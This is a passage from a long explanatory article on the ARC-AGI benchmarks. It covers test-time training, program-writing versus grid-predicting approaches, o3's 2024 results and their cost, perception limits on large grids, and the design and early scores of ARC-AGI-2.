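Greenblatt and Berman left the language model's weights unchanged, but Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, retrained its model on each puzzle. MindsAI held the private-set record of 34% when the prize began. Chollet said in the interview that without this retraining, Cole's model scored 1% or 2%. He welcomed the method because it let the model learn something while answering.

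The clearest published account of how this works comes from a team at MIT. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started with small versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable language model, and fine-tuned them on artificial puzzles. For each test task, they then did the following:

1. **Make practice puzzles.** Hide one of the worked examples and treat it as the test. A task with three examples yields three practice puzzles, each with two worked examples and a question whose answer is known. Changing the order of the examples yields more.
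2. **Transform them.** Rotate or flip all the grids in a practice puzzle, or swap colours throughout. The rule stays consistent within each puzzle because every grid changes in the same way. In the L-shape task from the first section, rotation produces the notch orientation that is missing from the examples. The team used up to 250 practice puzzles per task.
3. **Train briefly.** Adjust the model so that it gives the known answers a higher probability. The team did not change the original weights but trained a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter, separately for each task.
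4. **Predict several times.** Give the adapted model the real test input in its original form and in several transformed versions.
5. **Undo the transformations and vote.** Rotate or flip each predicted grid back, so that all the predictions answer the same question. Pick the three most common answers within each type of transformation, then the two most common overall. These are the two permitted attempts.

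The last two steps can be written compactly. For a transformation *t* whose inverse is *t*⁻¹, the candidate answer is

$$\hat{y}_t = t^{-1}\Big(\text{model}_{\text{adapted}}\big(t(\text{examples}),\, t(\text{test input})\big)\Big)$$

A model that has found the right rule should give the same candidate for every *t*. Mistakes are more likely to vary with the orientation, so they tend to split the vote.

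To find out which parts mattered, Akyürek and colleagues tested a model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 80 public evaluation tasks. Test-time training raised its accuracy from 5% to 29%. They then changed one part at a time:

| Change to the method | Share of the solved tasks lost |
|---|---|
| No rotations, flips or colour swaps in training | 55% |
| Training on single input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles | 38% |
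| One adapter shared by all tasks | 24% |
| Training only on the final answer, not on the outputs in the examples | about 10% |

The transformations mattered most and are also the part most specific to ARC, since the developer has to know that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still valid. The shared adapter did worse, probably because all ARC tasks look alike to the model but have conflicting rules, so training on one can undo what it learned from another.

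Larger models scored higher before this training, but afterwards the models with one billion and three billion parameters scored the same. The comparison is small, but it fits the foundation's view that learning at test time could do something that a larger model did not.

A Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 18.3% on the full set of 400 public evaluation tasks, and 47.1% with test-time training and voting. The same procedure gave 53.0% with another team's fine-tuned model. The public tasks were online and could have been in Llama's training data, and the researchers had tuned their settings on 80 of them. Leaked answers don't easily explain the size of the gain, though, because the model would have had them before test-time training too.

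The method also helped outside ARC, though less. It raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, mostly in ordinary language. The researchers could not use rotations or colour swaps on these tasks.

Chollet had a reservation about Cole's version because the model had first trained on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, whereas a child can do ARC without having seen anything like it. He said that trying to anticipate the test by generating huge numbers of puzzles would be cheating. By his own figures, though, Cole's model solved almost nothing until it also trained on the task it was trying to solve. The MIT model scored 18.3% before test-time training, which suggests that training on artificial puzzles could still account for a substantial part of a score.

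### Writing a program or predicting the grid

The MIT team's model used transduction, meaning that it wrote out the answer cell by cell from the examples and the test input, without stating a rule. Greenblatt's method used induction. It produced an explicit program and ran it to get the answer.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods directly. They wrote Python solutions for 100 training tasks, each with a description of the rule and code for generating new inputs. Language models then mutated and recombined these into about 100,000 artificial puzzles. The researchers trained two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these puzzles, one to write the program (induction) and the other to predict the output grid (transduction).

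On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the program writer solved 18.8% and the grid predictor 15.3%. Together they solved 26.5%, because they tended to solve different tasks. Li and colleagues also trained many copies of each model from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind of model tended to solve the same tasks, but a program writer and a grid predictor did not, so the difference came from the approach rather than from chance.

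The program writer was better at exact calculation, such as counting, and at rules that combine several ideas, while the grid predictor did better when the rule depended on a loose visual impression and was awkward to express in code.

They are also easy to combine, because the system can check a program against the examples and discard it if it fails to reproduce them. A predicted grid can't be checked this way, since the right answer to the test input is unknown, but the predictor always gives an answer. Li and colleagues therefore had the program writer try up to 2,048 programs, and used the grid predictor only if none of them fitted the examples. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer on the test input.

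Li and colleagues varied the training data and found that writing more solutions by hand hardly helped beyond a certain number, but generating more puzzles from the same solutions did help. This result is awkward for ARC because its designer had wanted tasks that developers could not mass-produce, and it means developers could improve their systems somewhat by using more computation.

Akyürek and colleagues later combined their method with this system and scored about 62% on the public evaluation tasks, above the human average of 60.2%. The combination scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. Test-time training also made the two approaches more alike. With it, the grid predictor could solve 73.5% of the tasks that the program writer solved, up from 42.2%.

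Chollet had expected the best results to come from combining approaches. In the interview, he described program search as a deep search through combinations of very few building blocks, and said a language model has millions of building blocks but combines them only in shallow ways. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued that deep learning alone would not be enough.

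That claim is hard to test because Chollet used "program synthesis" so broadly. In the interview he also counted test-time training, arguing that fine-tuning assembles a model's building blocks into a pattern that fits the task. If both writing code and adjusting a network's weights qualify, few methods that could solve ARC would count against the claim. The 2024 results supported the narrower claim that a frozen language model answering in one pass would do badly.

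### The results of 2024 and the 81% ensemble

The contest attracted 1,430 teams, none of which won the main prize. MindsAI led for most of it, reaching 43% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 4*, and 46% by September. It finished with the highest score, 55.5%, but gave up its claim to a prize by choosing not to publish its code. The ARChitects, who had also used test-time training, took first place with 53.5%. The next two entrants each scored 40%.

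ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) has the verified results for systems that did not have to meet the Kaggle limits. Here they are with the two leading Kaggle entries:

| System | Main method | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% |
| Berman | Programs written and evolved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Semi-private | 53.6% |
| The ARChitects | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% |
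| MIT and Cornell | Test-time training plus program writing | Semi-private | 47.5% |
| Greenblatt | Programs sampled from GPT-4o | Semi-private | 43% |

The scores come from two different sets of 100 tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But entrants limited to one graphics processor and downloadable models did about as well as those who could pay for the leading commercial models. All of these systems also did far more with each puzzle than answer it in a single pass. Up to that point, the year's results supported the foundation's view that ARC needed something besides larger models.

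In September, ARC Prize wrote that existing approaches alone would not reach 85%. Three months later, when it announced o3's result, it reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. The best single entry scored more than 25 points lower.

ARC Prize did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers, and the 81% figure depends heavily on that. One of the many programs may produce the right grid while the ensemble has no way to identify it. If the foundation counted every task that at least one entry had solved, 81% is an upper limit that the ensemble would reach only by choosing the correct answer whenever one was available. The teams had also repeatedly received scores on the same 100 tasks, which could have favoured entries that happened to suit those tasks.

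Although the figure was an upper limit, it meant that methods using little compute could produce the right answer to about four-fifths of the hidden tasks. Most of the puzzles could now be solved without a new idea or a huge pretrained model, which supports the claim that pretraining scale was not the only way to solve ARC. But a high score could come from a collection of specialized solvers, each good at some of the puzzles, which would be poor evidence of the general ability that Chollet wanted to measure. ARC Prize concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was saturating. It had already committed $75,000 in September to developing a successor with more tasks, fewer of which could be solved by brute force.

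## December 2024: o3 passes 85% on ARC-AGI-1

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a single model that scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The 81% ensemble had pooled the work of many teams. ARC Prize tested o3 and presented the result in a broadcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its head of research, Mark Chen.

o3 is a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model had given little sign of what was coming. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, only four points above Claude 3.5, and took 4.2 minutes per task compared with Claude's 0.3. Before o3, the best verified score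 on that set was Berman's 53.6%.

### The two runs

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 with 6 samples (complete attempts) per task and again with 1,024.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
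| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

ARC Prize estimated that the larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, or about 7.4 doublings. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. The gain looks larger when measured by errors, because the share of tasks that o3 got wrong fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. It also halved on the public tasks. If that pattern continued, halving the errors again would take another 172-fold increase in computation.

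In both semi-private runs, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation in the larger run went to more attempts, not longer reasoning in each one. ARC Prize did not say how o3 chose its final answers from the samples. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025) described the general technique as running many chains of reasoning in parallel and taking a vote or looking for a consensus.

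A hypothetical example shows why voting helps and why the gains shrink. Suppose 10% of the samples on a task give the right grid, and the rest are spread over many wrong grids, each appearing in at most 2% of samples. With 1,024 samples, the right grid gets about 100 votes and no wrong grid gets many more than 20. With 6 samples, there is a 53% chance that none is right. But if two particular wrong grids are both more common than the right one, voting will tend to select them for the two permitted attempts, and extra samples make that more certain.

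With 6 samples, o3 already beat Berman's system by 22 points, so most of its score did not come from mass sampling. Greenblatt, by contrast, had needed about 8,000 programs per task to solve half of the public tasks he tried. Chollet also wrote in the announcement that o3's result was not just brute force.

How firmly did o3 pass 85%? If the 100 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks of this kind, the standard error of the higher score is

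$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875\times 0.125}{100}}\approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 percentage points. The score is 2.5 points above the threshold, which is less than one standard error. Another hundred tasks of the same difficulty could easily have produced a score of 84%. On the 400 public tasks the margin is clearer, 6.5 points with a standard error of 1.4, but those tasks had been online for five years.

### Why o3 could not win the Grand Prize

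o3 was not eligible for the $600,000 prize, which was open only to offline Kaggle entries with published code. OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers and published neither its code nor its weights. ARC Prize said it would continue the competition until an efficient, open-source system reached 85%.

The computing limit alone would have ruled out o3. Entrants in 2024 had about seven minutes per task on one graphics processor. In the 87.5% run, o3 generated 57 million tokens per task, so it would have had to produce about 130,000 tokens a second on that processor.

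The 75.7% run qualified for first place on the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 spending limit. The 87.5% run cost far more and does not appear there.

### What the runs cost

OpenAI had not put o3 on sale when ARC Prize tested it, so the cost figures are estimates based on another model's price and vary with the model chosen. ARC Prize initially reported $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks and gave no cost for the larger runs. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, multiplied the $6,677 by 172 to estimate that the larger public run cost about $1.15 million.

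In March 2025, ARC Prize re-estimated the cost of the runs using the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts the new estimate for the 6-sample run at around $200 per task. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,000 to nearly $30,000 per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the costs using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

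Dividing ARC Prize's totals by its token counts gives the price per token behind each estimate. The semi-private runs then work out as follows:

| Estimate from | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize's current table lists the $27 as $26. It also lists $66,772, or $167 per task, for the 6-sample run on the public tasks, which is too high. At the new price of $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. The listed figure is ten times the original $6,677, so it is almost certainly left over from the March 2025 estimate. o3 used slightly fewer tokens per public task than per semi-private task, but the error makes the public tasks look six times as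 expensive.

The larger public run used 171 times as many samples as the smaller one, but its reported token count is only 86 times as high. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. If the token count is right, Willison's estimate was about double the correct figure.

Whether o3 qualified for the leaderboard depends on which price is used. At the March 2025 price, the 6-sample run on the semi-private tasks would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. Across the three estimates, o3 cost 4 to 40 times as much per task as a person in the smaller run, and several hundred times as much or more in the larger one.

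### Training on ARC puzzles, and the o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. It gave no further details.

This was normal in the competition. The leading Kaggle teams also trained on those tasks, and Li and colleagues trained on far more puzzles. But ARC Prize was comparing o3 with GPT-4o and o1-preview, which it had tested as general-purpose models and which, as far as it knew, had no such tuning. Some of o3's improvement over their scores of 5% and 18% could therefore have come from practice on the format. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version of o3 without this training and did not know how much difference the training made.

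The closest thing to such a test came four months later, when OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, although ARC Prize thought it had probably been exposed to some indirectly because they were online. The released model accepted images, while o3-preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and did not offer customers as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used.

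The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it often timed out or returned nothing, so it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize rightly refused to treat this as a score because the tasks that finished first were the easier ones. When the full results were ready in June, o3 at the high setting scored 60.8% and cost 50 cents per task. o3-pro, a version that uses more computation, scored 59.3% and cost $4.16 per task, so in that case the extra computation produced no improvement that a test of 100 tasks could detect.

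The released o3, without direct training on the puzzles or hundreds of samples, solved about 61% of the tasks, compared with 18% for o1-preview. Most of the progress since o1-preview therefore did not depend on the 300 training tasks. The 6-sample run of o3-preview scored 15 points higher than the released o3. The ARC training, the extra samples and the product tuning could all have contributed to that gap, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

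### Does o3 count as scaling?

Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and presented it as confirmation of his own view. In ARC Prize's report on the test, he wrote that the improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". He said that more computation would not have given GPT-4 these results, and that training bigger versions of the same design on more data was not enough.

Chollet described language models as stores of memorized programs. In his view, earlier models could only retrieve a program and run it, while a new problem requires combining several into one. He thought o3 could do this because its chain of reasoning is a kind of program, written in ordinary language, that the model composes for the task and then carries out.

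Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, though he said this was speculation. He compared this search to that of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game system, which explores a tree of moves and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. In o3, a second model would presumably judge which lines of reasoning looked promising.

He also pointed out that o3, if it worked like this, fell short in two ways of the program search he had recommended. Greenblatt's system could run a Python program on the examples to see whether it worked, but another model has to judge a plan in English, and that model may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. He thought o3 also depended on reasoning that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

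Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a simpler account on the day of the announcement, writing that o1 was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 came from scaling up that training further. OpenAI had said in September that o1's results improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. McAleese's account would explain o3 without assuming a tree search or a separate judge.

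The published test data aren't enough to tell which of the two accounts is right. The larger run used more samples of the same length, which fits simple repeated sampling, but the data don't show what happened within each sample. ARC Prize was also uncertain about how the released o3 worked. Most systems that write a single chain of reasoning had levelled off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1, and o3 at its medium setting did far better. The foundation suggested that OpenAI might be using a more advanced method of sampling or optimization, but called this speculative too.

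Whichever account is right, "architecture" is a misleading word for what changed. In machine learning it usually means the structure of the neural network, and neither Chollet nor OpenAI reported a new structure. The publicly known changes are in how OpenAI trained the model and how much computation the model used when answering.

One argument for calling this scaling is that reinforcement learning and test-time compute are general methods, not specific to coloured grids, and o3's score rose when OpenAI gave it more test-time compute. Patel had also said that believers in scaling expected these additions. Six months after Greenblatt predicted that scale would solve ARC, a large language model passed 85% without his Python interpreter. This was close to the result that the commenter under his post had said would refute the need for hybrids. Chollet could still call o3 a hybrid, but only by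 counting a chain of reasoning as a program.

The case against rests on models that lacked the new training. In ARC Prize's June 2025 results, Grok 3, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 5.5% when it answered without long reasoning, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4%. Both models were newer than GPT-4o but scored about the same as its 5%. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons before answering, scored 16.5% at its low setting and cost almost the same per task as Grok 3, about one cent. Training a model to reason therefore raised the score more than making it larger did. ARC Prize concluded that o3-preview had marked "the end of AGI scaling exclusively through pre-training".

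These results support that conclusion for ARC but don't settle the more important disagreement. If reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning counts as a new algorithm, the foundation was right in 2024 to say that one was needed. But once OpenAI had the method, it improved the results by applying more computation to it, and believers in scaling had never promised that the training method would stay the same.

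An experiment could help separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning on o3's score. Researchers would give base models of several sizes the same amount of reinforcement learning and measure how the ARC score depends on size, then hold the size fixed and vary the reinforcement learning. If only large models benefited from reinforcement learning, much of o3's success would be due to pretraining. OpenAI has the models to do this but has not published such a comparison for ARC.

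Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, partly because it still failed on some very easy puzzles. He expected the next version of the test to be much harder for o3. He said people would know that AGI had arrived when it became impossible to make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Reading the grid

With 1,024 samples, o3 still missed 34 of the 400 public tasks. One of them requires drawing a line between single blue squares and coloring blue every rectangle the line crosses. Willison could see the answer at once. Chollet took such failures as evidence that o3 differs fundamentally from human intelligence.

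Within days, the machine-learning researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, offered a simpler explanation in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*: many of the failures came from large grids. He sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and poorly above about 512 cells. o3 raised that limit to perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,024 cells, so once a model can handle somewhat more than that, most of the test is suddenly within reach.

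In the H-ARC data from LeGris and colleagues, how often people solve a task hardly depends on its size. o3 beat the average online worker on small tasks and did worse on the largest ones.

The difference probably comes from how each receives the puzzle. A person looks at a picture, while o3-preview received the grid as a long line of digits, row after row. Two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart. To answer, the model may have to write up to 1,800 tokens while keeping track of its position in the grid. In several failed tasks, o3's answer clearly followed the right rule but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size. Earlier models had sometimes done up to twice as well when researchers let them try each task column by column as well as row by row, which shouldn't matter to a solver that sees the whole grid.

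Large tasks might also require more reasoning, so the correlation with size proves little by itself. To change the size while keeping the rule, Bober-Irizar took 39 tasks that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, could solve on the first try, and doubled every row and column. To a person, the result is the same picture at a larger scale. o1-mini solved only 8 of the 39 enlarged versions.

Random variation between attempts can't account for a drop that large. Of the 57 tasks o1-mini had solved in ARC Prize's tests, it solved 39 again on the original grids, or 68%. On the enlarged grids it solved 21%. One weakness of the test is that enlarging a puzzle turns each cell into a block of four, so a rule about single cells becomes a rule about blocks, which the model may find harder to work out as well as harder to see. Bober-Irizar also had no access to o3, so the experiment shows how an earlier model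 failed and only suggests why o3 succeeded.

If he is right, ARC scores understated how well earlier models could reason and then overstated the improvement in o3. ARC Prize described o3 as a sudden step up in capability. A gradual improvement in handling long inputs would look like a sudden step on this test, because so many of the tasks are similar in size.

The enlarged puzzles also weaken Chollet's earlier argument that language models could read the grids. o1-mini could read a small grid and find the rule, but failed when the same pattern took up four times as many cells. Bober-Irizar wrote that it isn't unreasonable to expect a general intelligence to cope with larger grids, so he did not regard the failure as simply a fault in the test.

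Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that text and images each create different difficulties for models. Text flattens the grid into a single line. An image keeps the layout, but a vision model divides the image into fixed patches that may not line up with the cells.

### From $4,560 to two cents

No other model reached o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 until November 2025, when a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched it. ARC Prize treats preview results as unofficial, and Deep Think's cost of $44.26 per task is an estimate based on the price of a related model.

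OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed both in December 2025. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, says it was the first model above 90%. According to ARC Prize, as quoted by Willison, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, while o3-preview had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task. ARC Prize described this as a roughly 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year.

The price then fell much further. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, scored 89.0% at its highest reasoning setting, at a cost of two cents per task.

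| Date | System | Score on semi-private tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 87.5% | $44.26 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

From the first row to the last, the cost per task fell by a factor of about 230,000 in 19 months. That factor depends on the cost estimate for o3-preview. It would be about 170,000 with the December 2024 estimate and 1.7 million with the March 2025 estimate. The comparison also starts from an unusually expensive run, in which OpenAI used 172 times the computation of the 6-sample run to gain the last 11.8 points. DeepSeek's model is about 1,300 times cheaper than the 6-sample run and scores 13 points higher. That is probably the fairer measure of how much cheaper a given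 level of skill became. At $5 per task, a person now costs 250 times as much as the model.

Part of the fall in cost could reflect practice. Developers had seven years to train on the public tasks and similar puzzles, and ARC Prize had sent the semi-private tasks to many companies' servers since mid-2024. Retail prices also don't show how much of the saving came from smaller models, better training, cheaper hardware or lower profit margins.

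Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's digest of ARC Prize's tables, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98.0% on ARC-AGI-1 by March 2026, the same as the human panel. By August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5%, Claude Opus 5 97.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 96.5%. On a set of 100 tasks, the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is only two tasks, so the test can no longer rank the strongest models by accuracy. ARC Prize had already recommended in June 2025 using ARC-AGI-1 mainly to compare efficiency.

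The test also remains hard for systems that learn from very little data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that starts with random weights and learns only from ARC puzzles, including the worked examples of the evaluation tasks but not their test answers. Training takes an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and costs 67 cents for the whole set. The network solves 44% of the public evaluation tasks, about as many as GPT-4o did with thousands of sampled programs per task. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if one excludes language models and systems trained on many artificial puzzles.

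## March 2025: ARC-AGI-2 and its low first scores

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3-preview passed 85% on the first version. Chollet and colleagues had begun work on it in late 2021, before reasoning models existed, to fix flaws in the original. It kept the same format. At launch, no AI system reached 5%.

### What the designers changed

Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the private tasks in the 2020 competition were each solved by at least one team, mostly by brute-force program search. ARC Prize (2025) kept every task solved in that contest out of the new evaluation sets. Strong human solvers also scored over 97% on the first version without much effort, so its scores could not have separated good reasoners from exceptional ones.

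The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts to combine. The designers also studied how reasoning models failed and wrote tasks that require skills the models were weak in.

Some tasks need symbolic interpretation, meaning that part of the grid stands for something else. In task e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key: a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Here is a smaller, made-up puzzle with the same rule, where # marks the shape to be coloured:

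```
key                    shape          answer
A A A   B B B B B      # # # # .      B B B B .
A . A   B . B . B      # . # # #      B . B B B
A A A   B B B B B      # # # . #      B B B . B
                       . # # # #      . B B B B
```

The shape has two holes, so it becomes B. Its outline matches neither rectangle, and a solver that compares outlines or looks for symmetry fails. ARC Prize reported that on tasks like this, models tried symmetry, mirroring and other transformations but never assigned meaning to the symbols.

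Other tasks combine several rules that affect one another. Ciro Santilli has written out the full rule for task 1ae2feb7, in which a vertical red line divides the grid. On each row, the solver counts the squares of each colour to the left of the line. A colour that occurs *n* times then appears on the right in every *n*th column, starting with the first. The colour furthest from the line goes down first, and nearer colours paint over it. Suppose a row has three yellow squares and, closer to the line, two blue ones:

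```
yellow alone    Y . . Y . . Y . . Y
blue alone      B . B . B . B . B .
correct row     B . B Y B . B . B Y
```

A model that works out the spacing but paints the colours in the wrong order puts yellow in columns 1 and 7, and the whole grid counts as wrong. In task cbebaa4b, each object's position depends on where the solver put the previous one, so an early mistake misplaces every later object. ARC Prize found that models could consistently discover and apply one rule, or very few, but struggled when several rules interacted.

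The designers also wrote tasks in which how a rule applies depends on context. Task b5ca7ac4 requires stacking each shape on the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of its outline. If three shapes belong on the left and two on the right, a model that moves them all left places three correctly but scores zero.

### The four sets

The 1,000 public training tasks include many from ARC-AGI-1 and range from very easy to very hard. The designers calibrated the three evaluation sets, of 120 tasks each, by dividing the tasks so that people found each set about equally difficult.

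They did this because, on ARC-AGI-1, nobody could tell whether a gap like Icecuber's between public and semi-private scores came from overfitting or from easier public tasks. When the sets are equally difficult, a large gap points to overfitting or leaked answers.

ARC Prize expected a system that had not overfitted to score within one percentage point on all three sets. That is too optimistic for sets of 120 tasks. If a system can solve half of all such puzzles, the difference between its scores on two sets has a standard error of about 6.5 points from chance alone. Sets that are equally hard for people may also differ in difficulty for models. Chollet and colleagues put new tasks mainly into the hidden sets and left previously published ones in the public set, where they are more likely to have appeared in models' training data.

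### How people did

The foundation reports that 407 people tried 1,417 candidate tasks in its study, and it kept only those that at least two people had solved at least in part. It put tasks that most people solved easily into the training set, so the evaluation tasks were harder for people too.

The study produced several human scores, which measure different things:

| Score | What it measures |
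|---|---|
| 100% | Final evaluation tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Successful attempts at single test inputs, after selection |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all test inputs tried, including many that the designers rejected |
| 60% | The average person, in the March 2025 launch table |

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, argues that the leaderboard's human scores for the first two versions are misleading when compared. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is a panel score, while the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who tried all 100 private tasks. Listed together, the scores suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people. ARC Prize's announcement encouraged that impression by claiming "the same relative ease for humans", although the technical paper describes the new tasks as harder for people.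 The post argues that the right human figure is about 53%.

The averages may also understate what people can do. Participants earned a bonus for each task they solved, which, according to the post, gave them an incentive to skip the hard ones. Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many skips would have counted as failures.

Estimates of how long people take per task also vary. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 paper reports an average of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for an ARC-AGI-2 task, which is still about five times the ARC-AGI-1 figure.

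Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted how well people did. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving, not specialist skill.

### The first scores

The launch table compared the two versions. In the rows below, "estimate" marks figures that ARC Prize based on partial results or on the price of o1-pro.

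| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Base language model | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| o3-mini, high | Reasoning model | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| o1-pro | Reasoning model | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Reasoning model | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
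| The ARChitects | 2024 Kaggle winner | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| Average person | | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |

ARC Prize also guessed that o3-preview might reach 15–20% with thousands of dollars of computation per task. The $17 for people includes their attendance fee. The human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 is the New York University team's result for three attempts, although ARC Prize labelled every score in the table as using two. With two attempts, people scored 60.2%, almost the same as on ARC-AGI-2. However, the participants differed, with online workers taking ARC-AGI-1 and better-paid volunteers taking ARC-AGI-2 in person.

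In April, ARC Prize tested the o3 that OpenAI had released to the public. At the medium setting, it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 task. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 15 of the 120 tasks. ARC Prize had fuller results in June:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | 8.6% | $1.93 |
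| o3, high | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| o4-mini, high | 58.7% | 6.1% | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 5.9% | $0.49 |
| o3-pro, high | 59.3% | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 33.0% | 3.8% | $0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 5.5% | 0.0% | $0.14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | 0.0% | $0.01 |

The bottom two are base models. The others reason before answering, and all of them lost at least three-quarters of their ARC-AGI-1 score.

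The differences between the models' scores mean little. Claude Opus 4 beat o3 by only two or three tasks out of 120, although o3 was far ahead on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues advise against treating scores below 5% as meaningful, because they can result from chance. Their own results support this advice, since o3-mini scored 0.0% in March and 3.0% in the paper's table of 14 May.

The designers wanted ARC-AGI-2 to separate systems across a wider range of ability than ARC-AGI-1 did. For the first few months it separated them across a narrower range, and in April ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive tool.

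### How much of the difficulty is reasoning?

ARC-AGI-2's larger grids make a model more likely to misread a grid and fail the task. On the first version, Bober-Irizar had found that enlarging a puzzle was often enough to make o1-mini fail it.

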